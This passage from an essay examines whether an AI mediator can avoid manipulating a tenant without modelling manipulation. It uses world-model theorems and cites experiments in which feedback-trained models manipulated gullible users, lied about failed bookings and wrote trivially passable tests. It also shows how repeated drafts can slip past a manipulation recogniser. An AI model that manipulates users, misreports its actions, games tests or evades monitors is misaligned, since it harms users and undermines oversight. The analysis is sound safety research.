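This is a model in a serious sense, but the conditions are demanding. A language model that can reread the whole conversation before each reply doesn't have to compress it into a note, although training still has to fit what the model learns about people in general into a fixed number of parameters. The variety of problems matters too, because if none of the mediator's problems depended on how easily Tom can be frightened, the shortest adequate note would leave that out. In the deposit dispute, even an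 honest mediator's problem does depend on it.

Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility, and he wasn't sure whether his treatment of imperfect information would also work for entropy. A later paper, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), contains a proof for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge and minimises entropy. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues start from the many artificial-life systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them. They prove that whenever an agent regulates something, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. Because this interpretation fits every successful regulator, it doesn't help settle whether a mediator contains anything it could use against Tom.

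### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) give a more informative result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below that of the best possible policy. They ask whether this regret stays small when they change the environment, for example by fixing one of its variables at a new value. Such changes are distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions an agent learned in and those it later meets.

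Their theorem concerns agents whose regret stays below some limit under a large set of such shifts. A tester can use such an agent's choices to work out an approximate causal model of the environment, which is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities. The errors in these probabilities are zero when the regret is zero and grow in proportion to it while it is small. With more regret, the tester may miss weak causal links.

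An invented example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. A program guesses whether a tenant is anxious or calm and scores a point when it is right. If the rent falls due this week, 80% of tenants are anxious. The tester tells the program that she has made the rent fall due in a fraction q of cases and made the tenant calm in the rest. The chance that a tenant is anxious is therefore 0.8 times q, and the best guess changes from "calm" to "anxious" when this chance passes one half, at q = 0.625. The tester sees only the guesses, but if they change at q = 0.625, she can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%.

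Richens and Everitt apply this method to one variable after another. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that keeps its score high despite disturbances must have learned how the score depends on its immediate causes, then how those depend on their own causes, and so on back through everything that influences the score.

Of the theorems, this one comes closest to what P2 requires. A mediator that meets unfamiliar tenants faces a distribution shift. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to learn the treatment's effects, so to judge their risks well she has to know how it affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem's setting is easier than real life in one respect, because the agent learns which shift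 has occurred. That makes the result stronger, since whatever an agent needs when it knows the shift, it also needs when it doesn't.

### When the decision changes the listener

The guessing program has no effect on the tenants. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that the agent's decision can affect its score directly, but not through the environment. This assumption holds when diagnosing a patient from records but not when speaking to a person. A causal model from their theorem could therefore include what makes tenants anxious but not how a message affects them, which is what P3 requires.

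They expected the result to extend to agents that change their environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" here means that a decision affects the outcome by changing the environment. One of their examples is a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

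Their workshop paper from the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, sets out a method for recovering the causal model, but it assumes that the tester already knows the probabilities for whatever the decision affects directly. If the decision is which message to send, the direct effect is the change in the person who reads it. With this method, the tester would have to supply the immediate effect of the deadline on Tom and could recover only other parts of the model, such as what made him short of money.

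Richens and Everitt also prove a converse (Theorem 3) that is relevant to P4. A complete causal model of the environment is enough to find the best policy for any objective that depends on the model's variables, and an approximate model is enough to find a policy with small regret. Similarly, the owner who earned a fee per signature could use the honest mediator's table without any new data about tenants.

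The support for P4 is limited. The tester can recover only the variables that influence the agent's original score, so testing a mediator scored on whether tenants understand the offer may reveal nothing about what makes them sign. The policy also chooses among a fixed set of decisions. A mediator that knew how tenants respond to ten standard messages could pick the most manipulative one, but production skill also includes writing new manipulative messages.

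### Betting on how often Tom panics

Richens and colleagues consider agents whose actions each move the environment from one state to another with some probability P. The agent receives goals, which are either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. At δ = 0.1, for instance, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an optimal agent would.

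To recover P, a tester offers the agent a choice between two bets on the same series of trials. Suppose mentioning the deadline makes a calm tenant panic with probability 0.3. The agent has to mention the deadline fifty times, returning the tenant to calm in between. It can aim for at most r panics or for more than r, and its first move commits it to one of the two. An optimal agent aims for more than r when r is 14 or less, and for at most r when r is 15 or more, because 15 is the median number of panics in fifty trials. Without needing to look inside the agent, the tester goes through the values of r, sees the agent switch at 15, and divides by 50 to get 0.3.

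A less than optimal agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that its error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this bound for a common reaction and a rare one.

| Goal depth n | P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.3, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | above 1 | 0.05 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
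| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

At depth 2 the bound is nearly useless, because no estimate of a probability of 0.3 can be wrong by more than 0.7. At depth 201 the estimate must lie between about 0.25 and 0.35. Even a poor agent allows an accurate estimate if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of 1,801.

The last column is less favorable to P3. If one tenant in a thousand panics, a bound of 0.003 permits an estimate of zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, need not learn about rare transitions. An agent could therefore meet their standard of competence and have no information about the few people whom a given message would manipulate.

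The standard is also unrealistic in that the failure rate has to hold for every goal the theorem covers. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet this requirement, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. This is encouraging, though a tenant is far more complex than an environment with 20 states.

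A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agent can get from every state to every other. The bets depend on this, because the agent has to bring Tom back to calm fifty times and start again. But Tom can't forget that the offer expires at midnight, and once he has signed or stopped trusting the mediator, there may be no way back to where he began. The theorem also requires the probabilities to stay constant, but the fiftieth mention of a deadline would hardly affect Tom as the first did.

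One could answer that a mediator sees many tenants and each new one is a fresh start, so with fifty calm tenants in a row the bets make sense again. The recovered probability then describes calm tenants in general, and it applies to Tom only as far as the state description captures what is particular about him. That may still be enough for P3 if the states are detailed, since a doctor's knowledge of her next patient also comes mostly from other patients.

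### Agents that plan one step ahead

At a depth of 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its next step must achieve, no method can recover even a rough estimate of P from its behaviour. The missing bound is therefore a fact about such agents rather than a weakness of the proof.

This is because such an agent only has to know which action is best. If the mediator wants Tom's next reply to be calm, it has to know that evidence about similar cases is more likely than the deadline notice to keep him calm. It would send the evidence whether the notice would make him panic three times in ten or nine times in ten, so it doesn't have to know which is true.

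This separates the two readings of P3. A mediator that ranks messages correctly for each tenant has some information about that tenant, so the weak reading still holds. The strong reading requires predictions of each message's effects, which a ranking doesn't contain. The theorem shows only that agents of this kind can do without a listener model, not that they lack one. Training a mediator to consider nothing beyond the next reply might therefore avoid the need for the predictions in the strong reading, provided that the mediator could still settle disputes.

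### When the listener's state is hidden

The 2025 bound and the result on next-step agents apply to agents that see the complete state of their environment. A mediator sees only part of it, because it can read Tom's messages but can't see his panic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the bound to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that choose at random among their actions.

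Randomness makes the estimate worse. For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound at depth 201 is about 0.07 instead of 0.05. The failure rate must also be below one half, because at one half an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. Suppose an agent can aim for either one panic in a single trial or several calm reactions in a row. If P is 0.3, the probability of three calm reactions in a row is about 0.34, and the probability of four is 0.24. An optimal agent will therefore prefer three calm reactions to one panic, but one panic to four calm reactions. Those two choices alone place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. This supports P3, because even a less versatile agent's choices reveal what it knows.

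The extension to hidden states is less helpful than it looks. As Cifuentes points out, it holds even if the agent can't tell any two states apart. In that case, the agent can best complete the trials by acting at random until the right state and action have coincided often enough, which works because there is no penalty for delay. The agent only has to understand the arithmetic of the first choice. Adding a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

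The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what it observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities. A mediator's goals are likely to refer only to what it observes, because its developers can reward it for signatures, replies and complaints, but not for Tom's state of mind unless they can measure it. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the environment a tester could recover from an agent with such goals.

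### Prediction without a concept of manipulation

Suppose all these assumptions held and a tester recovered an accurate model of how tenants respond to each message (a listener model). She would still not know whether the mediator distinguishes a tenant who panicked from one who had already made up his mind.

Richens and Everitt's method takes the agent's score as known and recovers the environment. If the developers subtract points for manipulation, the tester has to start with their definition of manipulation, so she can't count it as something she found in the agent. Richens and colleagues describe the opposite problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which works out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. That would be the way to look for a concept of manipulation in the mediator's choices, but a tester can fully determine what an agent is rewarded for only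 by watching it act optimally in several environments.

Everitt connects the 2024 theorem to manipulation. His conference slides for Richens and Everitt's paper list as one consequence that robust agents "can understand harm, manipulation". The paper's explanation is that researchers, including Richens, have defined concepts such as manipulation, deception and harm in terms of causal models, and a robust agent has learned a model to which such definitions apply. The theorem ensures that the agent has the information it needs to form a concept of manipulation, but the agent might never sort its predictions that way, just as someone may know every bus timetable in a city without ever having asked which routes are fast.

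The 2025 theorem may not even guarantee that an agent has all the information it needs to model manipulation. Suppose fear and haste always appear in a tenant at the same time. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are consistent with either direction. But whether Tom hurried because he was afraid, or became afraid because he was hurrying, could affect whether the deadline bypassed his reasoning. An agent that copes with a large enough range of shifts does have to know which causes which. Adapting to new people, as in P2, therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals with familiar people.

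### What "contains a model" means

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model. The title suggests that the agent consults this model, but they do not prove that it uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

A table that lists the right first move for every bet about panicking tenants illustrates the difference. The table contains the probability of panic, since a tester can find the row where the move changes and do the division. But the table doesn't compute that probability and couldn't apply it to a question outside the table. A real system with billions of possible situations could hardly be a table of this kind, which is a good reason to expect something more compact inside it, though the theorems don't establish that.

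Direct evidence that a system uses a world model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt discuss a study of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards outside its training data. This shows that the network uses its model, but the result covers only one network and one game.

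Who can use the encoded information matters for P4. The recovery method needs only the agent's answers, so it would work on a system whose owner keeps its parameters secret. In principle, someone could question a scrupulous mediator about enough hypothetical cases, extract a listener model and give it to a manipulative mediator. The scrupulous mediator's policy would then have provided the means to manipulate Tom, though that mediator itself might be unable to use them.

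### Broad competence and a single restraint

All the theorems that recover a model assume a broadly competent agent. The 2024 result requires small regret under changes to every variable in the environment. The 2025 result is somewhat less demanding than it appears, because its proof uses only n of the possible goals for each probability. Those goals still require an agent that can handle long sequences. P3, however, concerns a mediator that is good at one thing, refraining from manipulation.

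Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude tasks in which one policy is best under every shift, because an agent could do those perfectly without learning anything about its environment. Avoiding manipulation, taken alone, may well be such a task. If the mediator were scored only on how few tenants it manipulated, it could send everyone the same harmless sentence. It would have zero regret in every town and with every kind of tenant, and a tester would learn nothing about tenants from its replies.

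The theorems begin to apply when the score also rewards being useful. Then the best message for Ines differs from the best message for Tom, and it changes again if Tom's rent is no longer due or landlords start to extend their deadlines. How complete a model the mediator needs depends on how many such changes it has to handle. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to reveal a less complete causal model. A mediator that handled only deposit disputes in one city under one set of rules might need only a very limited model.

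## Ways to avoid manipulation without modelling it

The theorems don't prove P3 for a mediator with a narrow task, so it could still be refuted by a counterexample: a design that contains no information about which messages manipulate whom, yet keeps a useful mediator from manipulating unfamiliar tenants. Several proposals seem to be candidates, though most of them shift some of the modelling from the mediator to the developers, an overseer or a filter.

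### Ignorance as a safeguard

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and hidden. If they are right, a system with no concept of manipulation may seem unable to manipulate anyone, because it can't intend to. A developer could then make the mediator safe by keeping it from learning what manipulation is.

Even on their definition, the conclusion doesn't follow. A four-year-old who cries to get sweets intends the effect on his parents without having a concept of manipulation. The definition is also open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues (2023) report Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator only has to intend some aim and be reckless about how he achieves it. A salesman meets that condition if he wants a signature and doesn't care whether he gets it by explaining the contract or by frightening the customer.

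Klenk describes a similar case for software in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Website owners run A/B tests, which show different designs to different visitors, and some tools automatically adopt whichever design sells more. The winning design may trick customers or wear them down, although nobody chose it for that reason. Suppose the mediator's owner tests the two messages from the invented table. The deadline notice wins, because 675 tenants in a thousand sign at once, compared with 550 for the other message. The tool then starts sending the notice to everyone, although neither the owner nor the tool has modelled its effect on Tom.

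Even if nobody intended it, the developer still has a product that panics people into signing, which is what she wanted to prevent. Saying that manipulation requires intent would make the reply to P3 succeed by definition, but she would still have that product.

The table also shows that a system can learn to exploit anxious tenants from less information than it would need to avoid exploiting them. The tool used only the column of immediate acceptances. To detect the problem, it would also have needed the column for a day later.

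### What reward alone can teach

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a language model learns when training rewards it for pleasing its users. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users gave the model's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training made the approved kind of reply more likely.

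The experiment covered 28 situations in four groups. Some users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. The rest asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to give in to temptation and telling others that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice when users seemed likely to enjoy it at first and rate the chatbot well afterwards.

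The therapy conversations are the most relevant to Tom. In one version, only 2% of the users were gullible and rewarded the model for encouraging them, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the gullible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the researchers left out the statement that these users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity detected no change in this model, because it behaved badly with only a few people.

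The training had therefore produced at least sensitivity, the weakest grade of modelling, without anyone labelling any messages as manipulative. But Llama had already been trained on a great deal of text about manipulation before the experiment. When the researchers let it reason in a private scratchpad, it quite often wrote about manipulating users for their own good. They caution against inferring intent from this, because the written reasoning may not have produced the reply.

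*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a simpler simulation that comes closer to testing whether an AI can avoid manipulation without a concept of it. The researchers trained small neural networks, each with a single layer of 100 units, to recommend articles to simulated users, and rewarded them with a point for every click. Networks this small are very unlikely to have had a concept of manipulation. Ordinary training led them to shift users' tastes considerably, and the shift was smaller when the researchers removed the incentive to cause it. Some shift would have happened anyway, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the articles were picked at random.

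The experiment by Williams and colleagues is limited as evidence about current systems because its models date from 2024, the largest had 27 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. The researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, though they think a small minority of real users could plausibly give it. A mediator that asked for a rating as soon as a tenant signed would create much the same incentive, since Tom might well feel relieved for the first few minutes.

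### Taking away the incentive

If rewards train a system to manipulate people, developers could change what they reward. Farquhar and colleagues propose doing this for parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to damage them on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designers train the system as if its actions had no effect on those beliefs, so they don't have to decide which beliefs to reward.

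An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises U(*a*, Z*ₐ*), where U is the reward and Z*ₐ* is the delicate state that results from *a*. Under a path-specific objective, it maximises U(*a*, Z₀), where Z₀ is the state that would have resulted from some default action. The reward still includes every effect of the action that doesn't pass through the delicate state.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. (One might prefer an agent that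 stopped to help.)

Such an agent doesn't try to influence the person's position, but it also doesn't try to avoid influencing it. Suppose Tom's fear is the delicate state and the evidence on similar cases is the default message. In the table, 55% of anxious tenants accept at once after reading the evidence and 85% after reading the deadline notice. Suppose also that 57% would accept after the notice if it left their fear unchanged, because a deadline is also a reason to decide. The mediator compares 57% with 55% and sends the notice. Tom panics, even though the mediator wasn't trying to frighten him and gets no credit for the other 28 points.

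Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but would survive being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove. Tom's fear at the end of a month without a deposit is probably not stable enough for the method to be safe.

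The designers also need a way to obtain the 57% figure. Experiments can't determine such figures for effects more than one step ahead without further assumptions, and a dispute usually takes many messages. The designers can calculate them in a simulation, but it would have to contain simulated tenants, which are a listener model. Someone also has to decide which parts of Tom's mind are delicate. If his beliefs about the claim are included, the mediator gets no credit for explaining the evidence to him. If only his fear is included, the mediator has a reason to mislead him without frightening him. Deciding what to include is a large part of forming a concept of manipulation.

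The designers do that work before anyone uses the mediator, and the finished mediator only has to compare the messages' scores. This partly avoids the requirement, in the strong reading of P3, that the system itself predict the effects of its messages and sort them. The approach works only for tenants whose fears are stable and whose minds divide up as the designers assumed.

### Judging one message at a time

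Some manipulation takes several steps. On Monday the mediator might remark that courts are slow, on Tuesday ask when Tom's next rent is due, and on Thursday mention the midnight deadline. Each message looks innocent, but together they could make him panic. If Tom signs, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the whole series more likely, because it credits early messages with rewards that arrive later.

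*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that breaks this connection. The method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The estimate must rest on the overseer's forecast, because basing it on what actually happened would again reward schemes that the overseer doesn't understand. The system can still learn to take steps that will be useful later, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

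In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward the researchers measured, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

However, the sentence that frightened Tom is a single message, and the researchers say MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within one step, such as sycophancy. In the therapy conversations that Williams and colleagues used, the chatbot wrote only one reply, so shortening its horizon would have changed nothing. A system trained with MONA also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how well a message will turn out.

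MONA's protection of Tom therefore depends on the overseer realising that the deadline will make him panic. During training, the overseer, rather than the mediator, can have the listener model and the concept of manipulation. The mediator learns which messages the overseer approves for which tenants, and it may need only a ranking, which is consistent with the theorem on next-step agents. But the ranking has to differ between Tom and Ines, so the mediator still carries information about who would be manipulated, and P3 still stands on its weak reading.

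### Trying not to influence people

The alternative is to penalise the influence itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) prefer this because even short-sighted recommenders can shift what people like in undesirable ways. Penalising a shift requires forecasting it, so they train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how preferences would change under an undeployed recommender.

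They also need a standard for which changes are acceptable, so they define some "safe shifts", such as the changes they would expect if users saw items at random. For each item a user chooses, they take its value under the preferences she has developed and subtract its value under the preferences she would have had after a safe shift. The penalty is the sum of these differences. The gap in the deposit table has the same structure, since it is the difference between the value of one signature in Tom's opinion tonight and its value in his opinion after a day.

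In the simulation, the penalised recommender scored best. A short-sighted recommender did 40% worse than that, and one trained to maximise long-term engagement did 35% worse than the short-sighted one. The simulated users' preferences followed a model from earlier research, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict real people.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between removing an incentive and hiding it. A heavy penalty on influence can remove the incentive, because the penalty for frightening Tom then exceeds the reward for getting his signature. Training a system on a false causal model, in which its messages don't affect his fear, only hides the incentive. In the deposit dispute, the mediator that ignores Tom's fear sends the notice to gain two percentage points. A mediator with a large enough penalty would not send it, but it needs to forecast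 how much the notice will frighten him. The penalty, which protects Tom from side effects, is therefore also the method that most clearly satisfies P3.

### Rules and proxies

Developers can also write rules. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the two companies' models should behave. A rule that just forbade manipulation would still require the mediator to recognise it. Only rules that a system could follow without that ability could count against P3. A rule requiring truthfulness is an obvious candidate, but it would have allowed the sentence about midnight, which was true.

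An AI could also follow a rule never to influence people in ways it wouldn't be willing to disclose. This would stop a mediator from waiting to mention the deadline until Tom was most anxious, since it could hardly explain that to him and keep his trust. The rule does less to prevent open manipulation, such as a guilt trip that its target recognises. Klenk also objects to treating manipulation as essentially hidden, because this shifts part of the burden onto the victims, who must learn to uncover it.

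Disclosure can even make things worse. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If the mediator told Tom that it earns a fee when he signs, he might feel awkward about refusing.

A system's willingness to disclose its reasons also protects users only to the extent that its account of those reasons is accurate. In the scratchpads that Williams and colleagues read, the model nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A mediator with the same habit would tell Tom that it mentioned midnight so that he wouldn't miss the offer, and he might be grateful.

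Another way to apply a rule is to have a second model enforce it during training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version by following written principles. This often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers also mixed in ordinary safety examples. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, though it did better on standard tests.

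A mediator forbidden to mention deadlines to anxious tenants might similarly learn to mention that the landlord is leaving on holiday in the morning. The developers could forbid that too, but only if they thought of it. Klenk doubts that any list of wordings would be enough, because the same words, such as "you promised to give it to me!", can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A rule relies on its author's predictions about how people will react, so it helps least with the tenants and situations she did not foresee, which are the ones P2 is about.

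### Aiming at good reasons

Klenk's indifference criterion suggests giving the mediator the positive aim of choosing every message for the reasons it reveals to Tom. The mediator could tell him when the offer expires, how similar claims have ended and what he can do if he lets the offer lapse.

Klenk sketches a way to check for this. A tester works out what the system would have sent if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular person, then compares that with what it did send. A difference may be a sign of indifference. If the system is a mediator that earns a fee per signature, the tester might find that it should have sent Tom the outcomes of similar cases but sent only the word "tonight". The check requires a good idea of what Tom would understand, which is part of a listener model, but no separate theory of what would manipulate him.

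Training such an aim is harder than describing it. If people rate the mediator's messages, they must be able to tell which ones reveal reasons, and Klenk thinks people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation.

### Staying inside a safe subset

Aiming at good reasons exposes a logical gap in P3. A mediator can avoid manipulation without knowing where it begins, as long as it has a sufficient condition for fairness, meaning some property that no manipulative message has, and sends only messages with that property. Similarly, someone can avoid poisonous mushrooms by eating only those sold in a supermarket, without knowing which wild ones are poisonous.

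Let F be the messages that meet the condition for a given tenant, and M the messages that would manipulate him. The mediator is safe if F and M share no messages. It does not need to know which messages outside F belong to M. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues take a similar approach to preference shifts. They name a few shifts they trust and treat any large departure from these as suspect, and they accept that this will penalise some harmless recommenders.

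A neutrally worded notice might meet such a condition. It could tell the tenant that the offer is open until midnight, that he is free to decline it and that declining doesn't affect his claim. Suppose the developers test the notice on a large group of tenants, some calm and some anxious, and those who accept at once are the same people who would accept after a day. The developers then let the mediator send it to everybody. The notice would reveal nothing about the tenant who received it, so the mediator would carry no information about who can be manipulated, and P3 would be false even on its weak reading.

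Then the mediator sends the notice to Vera. The last time she got an official message with a time in it, bailiffs arrived the next morning. To her, the line about being free to decline is what officials write before they take the furniture, so she signs at once. Neutral wording was a sufficient condition for the tenants in the trial, but not for her. P1 implies that a condition covering everyone must mention the reader as well as the wording.

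The mediator could send the notice only to tenants who clearly take such messages at face value, and refer the others to a human. Suppose 5 tenants in 1,000 are like Vera. The mediator can't identify them, but it can pick out 100 tenants it is unsure about, and all 5 are among them, so it refers 95 tenants unnecessarily. An observer could now learn about tenants from the mediator's choices. A tenant who gets the notice is not like Vera, while one referred to a human has a 5% chance of being like her, up from 0.5%.

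So P3 holds again on its weak reading, but the mediator knows a good deal about whom the notice won't manipulate and very little about whom it will. The mediator can't predict that Vera would sign, and it doesn't have to classify her reaction. This reply weakens the strong reading of P3 more than any other reply does.

Referring extra tenants makes the mediator less useful. A mediator that is worse at reading people might have to refer 500 tenants instead of 100 to be sure of including all 5, and one that turns away half the tenants hardly fits P2's description. To refer fewer, it has to learn what distinguishes Vera from other hesitant readers, which moves it towards a listener model. How much of the strong reading holds therefore depends on how many referrals the developers will tolerate. They can also never be certain that the 100 include everyone who should be referred, because the next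 tenant may misread the notice in a way that nobody in the trial did.

### Putting the recogniser elsewhere

A separate component, called a recogniser, could identify manipulative messages so that the mediator doesn't have to. It could check the mediator's drafts and block some of them, or warn the person who reads them. Smith and colleagues tested a warning system in an experiment with 488 people, who each chose a topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might recommend risky investments to someone who asked about managing money.

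About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged each manipulative reply to show whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated their belief in the chatbot's conclusion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, they moved 15.3 points towards it on average. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also thought the chatbot less ethical and less reliable. Most didn't confront it, and fewer than one message in twenty challenged its motives.

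This is a large effect, but the experiment included no honest chatbot. The warning might have made people equally suspicious of good advice, which in a deposit dispute could lead Ines to reject a fair offer. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the initial warning. Giving only the warning would not have required recognizing manipulation, because every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot.

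DISARM took the tags from the chatbot's own plans, not from an independent recogniser. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan that named any tactic it was about to use. The researchers had first tried to have a language model find the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, with kappa values between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11.

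DISARM therefore shows that people can use accurate information about manipulation, but the information came from the manipulator. The A/B testing tool that picked the deadline notice had no plan that an interface could display. For such systems, someone would have to build a recogniser that works from the messages and whatever is known about the listener. The poor results with text alone are consistent with P1, but a single pilot whose annotators often disagreed is not strong evidence.

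If someone did build a good recogniser, P3 would apply to the mediator and recogniser together, not to the mediator alone. The mediator could write messages without information about how Tom would take them, while the recogniser held the information about which ones would manipulate him. How the developers connect the two would matter as much as the quality of either. If they train the mediator to get its messages past the recogniser, it may learn to manipulate in ways the recogniser misses, as the booking chatbot did.

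Something similar can happen without any training. Suppose the mediator writes only manipulative drafts and may keep submitting new ones until one passes. If the recogniser misses one in twenty, independently each time, the chance that a draft has reached Tom after twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developers could reduce the chance to 5% by allowing only one attempt. But if the recogniser blocked that attempt, Tom would get no message, and the offer would expire at midnight without his knowing.

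## Whether recognising manipulation brings the ability to manipulate

According to P4, the information a mediator needs to avoid manipulating people is also enough to manipulate them, once the mediator has the persuasive competence it needs to be useful. The simplest reason to believe this is that a developer who has built a recogniser to block the mediator's manipulative drafts could change one line of code so that it lets only those drafts through. The objection was that a curator may be able to spot a forged Vermeer without being able to paint one.

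### The best liar about arithmetic

Philosophers have argued for something like P4 since antiquity. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), the travelling teacher Hippias claims that truthful people and liars are opposites. Socrates asks him who could lie best about three times seven hundred (366e–367a). An ignorant man who wanted to lie might give the right answer by accident, but Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, could give a wrong one every time. So the person best able to tell the truth about calculation is also best able to lie about it. Hippias agrees that the same is true of geometry and astronomy.

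A mediator that can't predict how tenants will react to its messages resembles the ignorant man. It manipulates some tenants by accident when it tries to inform them, and it would inform some by accident if its owner told it to manipulate them all. A mediator that can predict their reactions could consistently inform them or consistently manipulate them.

Socrates then goes beyond the earlier step about power, which is all P4 needs. He argues that the truthful man and the liar are the same man, and eventually that only a good person could do wrong on purpose (376b). Hippias can't accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either. His mistake is to treat someone who could lie as a liar, whereas the conclusion that a mediator's restraint is a disposition depends on distinguishing ability from character.

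Arithmetic also makes lying look easier than it is. Any number except 2,100 is a false answer, so whoever knows the right answer knows all the wrong ones. But a shopkeeper who wants to overcharge a customer needs a wrong total that the customer will believe. He might get away with 2,400 but not with 9,000, and he can't use arithmetic to work out where the customer would become suspicious.

In *Metaphysics* IX.2 (1046b), Aristotle explains why knowing how to produce something should also bring the ability to produce its opposite. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce disease as well as health, because the same account explains a thing and its absence. He adds that the account applies mainly to health, and to disease only "by denial and removal". A doctor who knows that dirt infects wounds knows one way to make a patient ill. But Aristotle also notes, at the end of the chapter, that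 people who can do something can't always do it well, so she may still be bad at poisoning people.

Heat has to act on whatever comes near it, but medical knowledge can be used either to cure a patient or to sicken them. A doctor can't do both at once, so something else must determine which she does. Aristotle says this is desire or choice (IX.5, 1048a10–11). Similarly, a disposition against manipulating determines what a mediator does with its knowledge of how to frighten Tom.

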